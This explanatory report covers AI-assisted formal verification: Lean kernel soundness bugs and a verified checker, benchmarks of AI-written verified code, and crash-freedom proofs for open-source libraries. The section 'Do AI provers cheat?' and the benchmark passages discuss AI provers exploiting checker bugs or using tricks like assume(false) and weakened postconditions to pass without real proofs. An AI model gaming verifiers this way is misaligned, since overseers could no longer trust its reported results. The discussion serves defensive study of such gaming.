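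The official kernel had gone years with very few such bugs, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the FRO, attributes the 2026 spike to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs, and notes that other proof assistants had a similar spike. The bugs were probably old, but AI made them easy to find, both for people who wanted to repair the kernel and for anyone who might want it to accept a false proof.

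### Paulson's spare car

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blamed the Collatz episode on two design mistakes. In his blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he first objects that kernels like Lean's do too much. Set theory and simple type theory start from a handful of principles. Their users derive everything else, including recursive data types, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson admits that deriving these types is tedious.

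The second objection is to storing proofs. Lean keeps a complete proof term so that a separate program can check it later. Machine Logic's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) contrasts this with an older design, LCF, in which "theorem" is a protected type of data. Only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system can discard the steps. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

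De Moura's first postmortem appeared two days later. It defends the practice without mentioning Paulson. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura also considers it a main advantage of proof terms that the kernel can check them in its own process, separate from the untrusted parts of Lean.

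Paulson has the better argument about size. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's logic, and Breitner wrote a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. This is close to what Paulson recommends. On independent checking, the evidence has shifted towards de Moura's view, because nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's system found in the official kernel.

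But a second checker protects better against accidents than against an adversary. Two programs written by different people seldom have the same bug by chance, but an adversary who can search both for weaknesses needs only one invalid proof that both accept. Kumar's repository showed that such a proof could exist. Adding more checkers makes such a proof harder to find but can't rule it out, whereas proving the checker itself correct would rule out this kind of attack.

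### A checker with its own proof

Mario Carneiro had been working towards such a proof for years. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, comes with a formal description of Lean's logic and an unfinished proof that the checker follows it. As of the summer of 2026, the consistency proof didn't cover inductive types. The checker also had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had copied that part of the design. Finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

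Breitner looked for a faster route and, on July 30, asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a small system of set theory. For example, whenever it concluded that an expression e had type t, it would also have to prove that the set representing e was a member of the set representing t. This doesn't prove the checker correct in general, but each proof it accepts comes with a justification in a simpler logic. Within weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the additional proofs made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

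The successor, con-leche, does not have to justify each step, because a single theorem covers everything the program will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof in Lean, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). De Moura announced on October 15 that Lean included con-leche, eleven weeks after Breitner's first request to Claude. Comparing those eleven weeks with Carneiro's years of work is a little unfair, since con-leche's proof follows Carneiro's account of how to interpret Lean in set theory.

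The theorem is that con-leche is consistent, here meaning that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. In Lean, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the terms of that type. `False` is defined without any proofs, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

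The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall that Lean's logic corresponds to the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. A contradiction in either system would imply one in the other. Set theorists have studied such cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, so this assumption is much safer than assuming that a large program is correct.

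The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, even though doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. The risk from this circularity is limited, because the kernel could have accepted a faulty proof only if Claude's proof happened to exploit an undiscovered bug, and other checkers can examine the same proof.

Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

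The consistency theorem guarantees only that con-leche won't accept bad proofs, and a program that rejected everything would satisfy it too. Evidence that con-leche is useful, including its speed, therefore has to come from running it on real libraries. When Sutherland tried the version included with Lean 4.36 on the Riemann proof, it declined the file because it didn't support one kind of definition in it. That is the right way for a checker to fail, since it causes a delay but never lets a false theorem through. A newer version accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

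### Faults below the kernel

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code, but a computer runs the compiled version together with Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers. Both the compiled code and the runtime can have faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the runtime, found by feeding a verified compression program large numbers of unusual inputs.

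In another case, Lean's definition of a function that cuts up text gave one answer for an extreme input, while the compiled function gave another. The security firm Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 and turned the contradiction into a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, shown in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on `native_decide`, which accepts the results of compiled code. Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed this reliance. But con-leche is also a compiled program, so a similar fault could in principle make it behave differently from the source code that Claude proved correct.

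Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to produce a proof that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning that con-ron accepts a proof only if the algorithm would. Since both programs follow the same verified algorithm, any remaining error is most likely to come from a compiler or runtime, and Lean's and Rust's are unlikely to share a fault. A false proof that passed both programs would probably have to exploit one fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a different one in Rust's. The Collatz disproof also exploited two different faults at once, but those were in the checking logic.

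| Checker | Language | Proof of its correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None |
| nanoda | Rust | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's algorithm |

A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs all five. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the normal one might give a wrong answer. Lean4lean will still be worth having once its proof is complete, because its design closely follows the official kernel, so the proof would provide more evidence about the program most people use. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

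### Do AI provers cheat?

Some Lean users had begun to worry that an agent faced with a hard theorem might look for a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner considers this theoretical so far. As of December 2026, he had never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts designed to make an agent look sneaky.

This is one person's experience, although few people are better placed to notice exploits. It excludes any that nobody detected, and most provers have had little incentive to look for exploits because they could often find a real proof. That incentive could grow in a system like AlphaProof, which learns from whatever Lean accepts. A false proof that passed during training would earn the same reward as a valid one, so training would encourage the system to find more false proofs. A verified checker is therefore useful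 in training, well before anyone relies on a certificate.

### Rechecking fifty million lines

External checkers read an exported copy of a proof, and these copies are becoming very large. The Fermat library has 13 million lines, and de Moura reports that a repository for a single result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has passed 50 million. Some Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura says the current approach doesn't scale to projects of this size.

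The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof produced a 62-gigabyte export, which con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check. At the same ratios, a billion-line proof would need an export of about 3.6 terabytes and almost 3 terabytes of memory, but only a little over three hours on the same 64 threads. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that con-leche would run short of memory long before it ran short of time. The official kernel is limited by time instead. It checks an export on a single thread, and it had not produced a verdict on the Riemann proof by the time con-leche and nanoda had both finished.

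De Moura wants a more compact export format and incremental checking, in which an external checker would examine only what changed. Safety certificates would benefit most from incremental checking, because developers keep changing the systems that the certificates cover.

### From Lean's kernel to a safety verifier

Con-leche is the strongest case so far of AI building the verifier, one of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expected people to rely on a few hundred lines of human-written checking code. AI wrote con-leche's checking code, and people can instead rely on a theorem about that code, provided they understand what the theorem says and trust the compiler and hardware.

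The result also applies to safety certificates more directly than most mathematical results do, because con-leche can check any certificate that can be written as a Lean proof using only the features it supports.

Conditions were unusually good, though. Lean's rules were already precise enough for several people to have written kernels from them, and Carneiro had worked out what it would mean for the rules to be sound. Mathlib provided a huge collection of proofs that a working checker should accept. Breitner knew the official kernel well enough to review repairs to it, and could recognize when an approach wasn't going to work. It's unclear how much of con-leche Claude could have produced without his supervision, and most people who want a safety certificate won't have a supervisor with that expertise.

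The guarantee also stops at Lean, since con-leche can't check the answers of the solvers behind Dafny and Verus.

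## Benchmarks of verified code in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Researchers usually measure how well AI systems write verified code in Dafny, Verus or Lean. The work has three parts: writing a program, writing a specification, and proving that the program meets the specification. A model can be good at one part and bad at another. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, tests the parts separately on about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. Of the ten models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest scores, counting only its first attempt at each problem:

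| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Write the program from an English description | 92% |
| Write the specification from the description | 48% |
| Write a Verus proof, given the program and the specification | 14% |
| Write all three from the description | 5% |

By October, writing the proofs was no longer the obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in 35 hours for $1,792. This isn't strictly comparable with earlier results, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and could submit up to 40 versions of each proof, though none needed more than seven. On the original Verus task, Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts at each.

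Experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications in advance, so these results don't show that AI has become better at writing them. Some other benchmarks also supply part of the solution, which makes their scores easy to misread. *P³* (2026) shows that DafnyBench supplies both the program and the specification, AlgoVeri supplies only the specification, and Verina and CLEVER require the AI to write the program, specification and proof.

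### Revising an attempt after errors

In most of these tests, the model works in a loop with the verifier. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a file that contains the specification and gaps for the code and proof. The model fills the gaps, a script checks for known ways to cheat, and the verifier checks the whole file. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks.

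In one VeriContest problem, the program reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly moving the last digit of the variable `cur` to the end of the variable `res`. Starting from 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). To prove the program correct for every input, the model has to find an invariant, a property that each pass through the loop preserves. Here, the invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer. It is true at the start, and once `cur` is 0 the answer is `res`. Opus 5.5 found this invariant and finished the proof in three submissions and about two minutes. Error messages can show that an invariant is too weak, but the model has to think of a better one.

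Only some models benefit from the verifier's messages. In the *AlgoVeri* tests (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of revision. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds and would have done as well by starting afresh each time.

The script looks for tricks such as `assume(false)` and replacing the postcondition with `true`. Either would let a model pass without proving anything useful.

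### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

The scores below are for different tasks, so they show progress within each benchmark but not which benchmark is harder. "Resolved" means a system proved either the theorem or its negation.

| Benchmark | What the system writes | Early score | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | Hints for the proof | 68%, June 2024 | 89%, September 2025 |
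| Verina, 189 Lean tasks | Proof | 4.9%, 2025 | 100% resolved, October 2026 |
| CLEVER, 161 Lean problems | Specification, code and proof | 1 problem, 2025 | 59 problems, 2026 |
| Vericoding benchmark, 12,504 specifications | Code and proof | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27%, September 2025 | – |
| AlgoVeri, 77 algorithms | Code and proof | Dafny 40%, Verus 25%, Lean 8%, early 2026 | – |
| VeriBench, 884 tasks | Lean program, specification and proof from Python code | 0.29 out of 1, 2026 | – |
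| Vero, 43 repositories | Code and proof | 27 repositories, August 2026 | – |

Verina went from very hard to fully resolved in little more than a year. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9%, according to *VERINA*. Later that year, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved 160 of the benchmark's own programs correct and showed that 23 others violate their specifications. One of the 23, described in Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, should return the k most frequent numbers in a list, with tied numbers in the order in which they first occurred. The program doesn't guarantee that order, and Aristotle's counterexample is the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2, where 4 and 1 both occur twice. Because 23 of the benchmark's 189 correctness theorems are false, no system could have proved more than 166 of them, or 88%.

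*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system in which copies of Claude Fable 5 delegate parts of a proof to one another. EasyProver resolved all 189 Verina tasks and 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a set drawn from industrial verification projects. General language models had earlier resolved less than 2% of NTP4VC tasks.

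EasyProver also resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, where Gemini 3 Flash had scored 8%. But EasyProver only had to prove or refute a fixed theorem for each task, while Gemini also had to write the program. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports an earlier proof-only result on AlgoVeri. The benchmark doesn't include programs, so that test used ones GPT-5.2 had written beforehand.

Because the older benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues generated a harder one, AEGIS, from Rust programs translated automatically into Lean. These programs use fixed-width integers, so a proof must also show that no calculation overflows and no index falls outside its array. Given half an hour per statement, EasyProver proved 53% of a sample of 2,000.

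Whole repositories are also harder than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 minutes to write the code for a multi-part Lean project and prove that it meets every specification. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting passed 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove often depended on the same few missing invariants. In the completed projects, helper lemmas made up nearly three quarters of the proof text, and most of these projects used at least one lemma for several specifications. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem built a far larger library of shared lemmas, but they had eleven days, so the time limit probably contributed to Vero's lower scores.

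### Why Dafny scores are higher than Lean scores

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models and counted a task as solved if any of them solved it. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

Dafny's solver does much of the proving, and Dafny programs can use unbounded integers. Verus also has a solver, but the model must handle Rust's fixed-size integers and its rules about which part of a program may change which data. In Lean, the model has to supply the proof itself, and most of the Lean code in its training data was mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini's errors fit these differences. In Dafny, syntax errors soon disappeared and the model could work on the logic. In Verus, it made syntax errors through all 15 rounds, and in Lean it kept citing lemmas that don't exist.

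Some of the gap came from the tasks, though. The vericoding benchmark includes 603 Lean tasks based on the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. These tasks use a Lean feature that was new at the time, and the models solved 7.6% of them, compared with 78% of the Dafny versions. Without these tasks, the Lean score would have been about 33%. AI systems had also translated many of the specifications between languages, which can change their difficulty. If the Dafny version of a task only requires a program that never reads outside an array, while the Lean version requires the right answer, comparing the two scores reveals little about the languages.

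AlgoVeri was designed to avoid this. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as finding shortest paths or keeping a search tree balanced. Gemini 3 Flash still scored highest in Dafny, with 40%, compared with 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex also scored highest in Dafny, with 43%, but scored 12% in both Verus and Lean, so the ranking of those two depends on the model.

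By October 2026 solver automation was much less of an advantage, at least for proofs about short programs. Opus 5.5 did about equally well on VeriContest in Verus and in Lean. As Serbanuta and colleagues point out, anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas Verus gives only a solver's verdict. As AI takes over writing Lean proofs, there is less reason to accept Verus's weaker guarantee in exchange for automation.

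### A sorting function that returns nothing

A perfect proof score can still be worth little if the specifications are weak. Here is a Dafny program that meets its specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires every earlier element of the output `b` to be no larger than any later one. An empty list has no elements to compare, so it satisfies the condition, and Dafny accepts a sorting function that throws its input away. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input wouldn't be enough, because the program could return a list of zeros. The missing condition is that the output contains the same elements, each the same number of times:

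```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

For the input [3, 1, 3], this rules out both the empty list and [1, 3], leaving only [1, 3, 3]. The two conditions together allow exactly one output for every input.

Even this specification doesn't require speed, so a slow method such as bubble sort satisfies it as well as a fast one does. In AlgoVeri's Dafny tests, 56% of Gemini's answers passed the verifier, but only 40% also passed a check in which another language model judged whether they used the requested algorithm and no tricks. In one common failure, the model wrote and verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

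Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

Benchmark designers have several ways to catch faulty specifications. The simplest is to test the specification on examples with known answers. A specification for sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] as the sorted form of [3, 1, 3] and reject deliberately wrong outputs such as the empty list. VeriContest includes separate sets of correct and wrong cases for this purpose. But a computer can't run every specification, because some make claims about infinitely many values. Of the 1,007 specifications that Serbanuta and colleagues restated for their Lean verifier, the test cases could validate only 658.

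Another method is to remove one condition at a time and check whether the specification then accepts new outputs. If it doesn't, the condition was redundant. Zhao and colleagues did this for some of their hardest specifications. The method shows whether each existing condition is needed, but it can't reveal a missing one.

### CLEVER and its reference specifications

CLEVER uses a stricter check. The model reads an English description and writes a Lean specification without seeing a reference version that a person wrote. It must then prove that the two are equivalent. If P is the model's specification, Q the reference, f a program and x an input, the theorem is

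∀f, (∀x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x, Q(f, x)).

Two specifications are equivalent if any program that meets one on every input also meets the other. Suppose P requires only a sorted output, while Q also requires the output to have the same elements as the input. Every program that meets Q meets P, but a program that always returns an empty list meets P and not Q. The equivalence proof therefore fails in one direction, which shows that P is the weaker specification.

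Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested how well this works by running three AI agents on all 161 CLEVER problems. They found errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. A frequent mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might say that the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number, which no program can satisfy when the list is empty.

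The check also has weaknesses that better references wouldn't remove. In another 13 problems, the agents' specifications and the reference were different but reasonable readings of the description, usually differing on unusual inputs that the description didn't cover. Any two impossible specifications also count as equivalent, because no program meets either of them. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

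Trying to write a verified program didn't reliably expose the errors either. Claude produced programs with valid proofs for 34 of the flawed specifications, and this happened more often when the error made the specification weaker.

Claude solved 59 problems from start to finish by CLEVER's own standard, compared with one for the best system in the original paper. The original tests used older models and allowed only ten minutes per problem. At the proof stage alone, EasyProver later resolved 113 of the 143 problems that ran on its version of Lean.

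### How well AI writes specifications

Measured success at writing specifications depends heavily on the judge. By the agents' own assessment, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 problems in at least one of its runs, but it could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference. The 67 is probably too low, because the audit found that half the references were wrong, and the 159 may be too high, because AI agents did the judging. The 48% on VeriContest and 52% on Verina are more trustworthy, but they come from older models.

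*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gives the least encouraging result. An agent receives a working Python program and has to write a Lean version, state theorems that describe what it should do, and prove them. The benchmark scores whether the file compiles, whether the proofs are complete, and how closely the theorems match those a person wrote for the same program. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an average. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 0.46, whereas their average is 0.7.

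OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, scored 0.29, and Claude Code scored 0.22. Every file from both agents compiled, but their theorems scored no more than 0.105 for similarity to the human ones. A language model estimated that similarity, and such estimates agree only moderately with human judgements. An agent can also choose useful theorems that differ from the reference. The similarity score therefore probably understates what the agents can do, but it does show that they seldom choose the properties a person considered central.

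Researchers have begun to treat specification writing as a separate skill. *Verus-SpecGym* presents a benchmark of 581 tasks, based on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, in which the agent writes only the specification.

A faulty specification can also be too strong, and proofs can help detect this. Vero lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Such proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't reveal a missing requirement. Test cases and two-way comparisons can, but only when someone already has trusted answers or a trusted specification.

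### Claude Code at Galois and lean-zip

General-purpose coding agents have also worked on larger verification projects outside benchmarks. In 2025, Mike Dodds of Galois, a company specializing in software verification, tried Claude Code on a formalization in Lean. He found that the agent could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

Agents needed less help by early 2026, when Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, at every compression level and for any input below a size limit.

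This guarantee is valuable because a compression program must not corrupt files. But the theorem alone doesn't require lean-zip to make anything smaller, since a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The evidence that lean-zip compresses data in the standard format comes partly from the tests.

Testing lean-zip exposed the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. It also showed that a malformed archive could make lean-zip itself fail, in a part of the code that nobody had verified.

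## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries, 2026

Claude wrote lean-zip as a new program in Lean so that it could be verified. Most of the software people depend on already exists, a lot of it in C, and few maintainers would rewrite it to get a proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published proofs about existing code, covering 239 small test programs that exercise 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved, within a mathematical model of a computer, that these programs can't crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Theorem combines formal verification with AI models trained to write and check proofs. Its co-founder Jason Gross told VentureBeat that AI already produces code faster than people can review it.

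The motive for the proofs was security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. A theorem that covers every input holds no matter who chooses the input, so it protects against AI attackers as well as human ones.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

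The project started from fuzz tests, so people didn't need to write 239 new specifications. A fuzzer repeatedly runs other software on random or slightly altered inputs and records the inputs that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for open-source software. A library can't run by itself, so someone writes a short test program, or entry point, that receives bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the library.

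Here is a made-up library function in C, with a fuzz test for it:

```
int sum_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  if (size == 0) return 0;
  int n = data[0], total = 0;
  for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += data[i];
  return total;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  sum_record(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The first byte of the input gives the number of values that follow, and the function adds up those values. For the bytes 3, 10, 20, 30 it returns 60. If the input is only 3, 10, the function reads two bytes past the end because it doesn't check that the input contains three values.

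A fuzzer would find this bug almost at once, but other bugs need a particular combination of bytes. If only one value of a four-byte field triggers a fault, a purely random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of containing that value. Real fuzzers improve on those odds by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, but they still test only the inputs they run.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then wrote the proofs. For the example above, the theorem would be roughly:

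for every string of bytes d shorter than 64 MB, running the test program on d ends in a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

An attempt to prove this for `sum_record` gets stuck at `data[i]`, which is safe to read only if i is less than `size`. The loop guarantees that i is at most n, but nothing guarantees that n is less than `size`. Inputs whose first byte is too large are therefore worth testing. Inserting `if (n >= size) return 0;` before the loop fixes the function and lets the proof continue. The sum can't overflow, since it has at most 255 terms of at most 255 each, or 65,025 in all.

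OpenNET reports that while building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

When a proof depends on a fix, the theorem applies only to the repaired program, so people who run the old version have no guarantee until they update. Somebody also has to review the fix, because an easy way to stop a parser from crashing is to make it reject more files, and a theorem about crashes would not rule that out. A library's ordinary tests would catch the crudest of these repairs.

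The strength of each theorem depends on what its test program does. If the program only calls the library, as in the example, the theorem would still hold if `sum_record` returned 7 every time. But a failed assertion counts as a failure, so a test program can also check results. A test for a compression library could compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original. A proof that this assertion never fails would show that the library preserves every input up to the size limit, which is close to the main theorem about lean-zip.

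### The processor and the process

The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set. The first of the world model's two parts is a machine-code semantics, a formal description of what each processor instruction does. For example, the instruction `lbu a4, 0(a5)` loads a single byte, as `sum_record` does on each pass through its loop. Under its rule, the processor reads the byte at the address in register a5, puts it in register a4 with the remaining bits set to zero, and moves on to the next instruction. The semantics needs a rule like this for every instruction the program can reach.

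The second part describes what a Linux process's memory contains when it starts and what happens when the process requests something from the operating system, such as more memory or permission to exit. The theorem doesn't cover the operating system's own code and assumes that Linux behaves as described.

At the machine level, nothing marks the end of the C array `data`, so a read two bytes past it usually returns whatever is stored there, and the program continues. Such reads can leak passwords or keys without causing a crash, so it matters that the property also covers memory-safety errors.

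The model covers a single-threaded, statically linked program, whose file already contains all the library code it will run. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the risks outside the model. A dynamically linked program loads shared libraries from the user's computer each time it starts, so a proof about the program's file can't cover the code in those libraries.

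### Why Claude worked on compiled code

The proofs are about the compiled programs. Proofs about the C source code would have been shorter, but their results would have depended on the compiler, which may have bugs. Even a correct compiler can surprise programmers, because C leaves the result of some operations undefined, including signed integer overflow, and the compiler may assume that these never occur. For example, if a programmer writes `if (x + 1 < x)` to detect signed overflow, the compiler may delete the check, since the condition is never true without overflow. A proof about the source code has to account for all such rules, while a proof about the compiled program applies to the code the compiler actually produced, with or without the check.

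Verifying compiled code also simplifies the work, because programs written in C, C++ or Rust all compile to the same kind of instructions. One description of RISC-V therefore serves for every language, while verification at the source level needs a separate model of each. OpenNET points out that nobody has to rewrite a library in a language designed for verification.

The proof also covers code that source-level verification often leaves out. The buffer overflow that affected lean-zip, for example, was in Lean's runtime, which the theorem did not cover. A statically linked program includes its supporting code, so a theorem about the whole file has to account for that code too.

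Each proof is about one particular sequence of bytes, and a new compiler version or a different optimization setting produces a different sequence. The developers of seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify one change to the C code. Proofs about binaries can need new work even when the source code stays the same, which is only practical if AI does that work cheaply.

### 180 million lines of Rocq

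According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The two figures roughly agree, since 239 proofs of that size would total 143 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, which doesn't fit the figure per binary.

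| | seL4, 2009 | Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The code behaves as its specification allows | Test programs exit normally on every input below 64 MB |
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500 | Compiled tests of 123 libraries |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Written by | People, in about 20 person-years | Claude |
| Compiler | Assumed correct | No assumption needed |

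At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, writing 180 million lines by hand would take 18,000 person-years. This overstates the labor saved, perhaps by a lot, because machine-written proofs tend to be repetitive, as the Fermat proof was, and a line about one processor instruction usually takes less thought than a line about an operating system's design. Still, nobody would have considered proving crash-freedom by hand for 123 libraries.

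The table also shows that the project achieved this breadth by proving less about each program than the seL4 team proved about its kernel. The seL4 team had to write and repeatedly correct a specification of everything the kernel does. "Doesn't crash" can be stated once and applied to any program, so the same approach could work for an XML parser and a compression library without an expert on either.

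### A published standard and a Python interpreter

Two other results go beyond crash-freedom. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib compression format.

The zlib standard is short and exact. A zlib file starts with two header bytes that, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. A common pair is 78 and 9C in hexadecimal, which make 30,876, or 31 × 996. The compressed data comes next, followed by a checksum of the original data, computed from two running sums modulo 65,521. The first sum starts at 1 and adds each byte. The second starts at 0 and adds the updated first sum after each byte. For a file that contains only the letter "a" (code 97), both sums are 98.

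Rules like these are easy to turn into a formal specification, and that specification is stronger than lean-zip's main theorem. A program that left its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, but its output would violate RFC 1950 at the header. The standard dates from 1996, so nobody can have adjusted it to suit a proof, and it offers the same protection as the agreed wording of a famous conjecture.

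The project also generated a Rust interpreter, which runs programs written in a subset of Python, and a Verus proof that the interpreter matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard Python implementation. The specification was harder to get right here because CPython is a large C program that no one has described in full mathematical detail. A formal account of how Python programs behave could therefore easily be wrong, and a correct proof would then show only that the interpreter shared the error.

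To check this, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. The rest, about 850 programs going by that percentage, were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

The proof covers every program in the subset, but the evidence that its specification describes the real CPython comes from a sample of randomly generated programs, which is only as varied as the generator made it. For AI safety, this experiment may be more instructive than the crash-freedom proofs, because it shows how to test a formal description against a real system that nobody designed to match it. The trials were easy to run because each was a short computer program. A comparable test of a power grid model would have to rely on records of the grid's past behavior, or on experiments that no operator would allow.

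### What the proofs leave out

The 239 entry points average about two per library. The proofs don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls, or functions that the tests call only in a restricted way. An application can also misuse a library that passed, for instance by giving it the wrong length for a buffer. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that Claude proved libexpat can't crash, even for the repaired version.

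The choice of platform is a bigger limitation. The project used RISC-V programs linked with musl, a small C library. Its own account acknowledges, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically with glibc, a larger C library. Most users therefore have no theorem about the exact software on their machines. They still benefit from the bug fixes, because a mistake in C source code usually remains whichever processor the code is compiled for.

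Moving to x86 is hard but evidently possible. A week after the Anthropic project appeared, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof about a complete run of a statically linked x86 program that uses glibc. Leip believes it is the first of its kind. Zellic and V12 had started in mid-September, using frontier AI models and expert guidance, and built their formal model in Lean.

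Leip illustrates the difference in difficulty with the C function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. Musl's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor is optimized for speed and has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps and 12 places where the function can return. Even a trivial program runs this code, because glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up.

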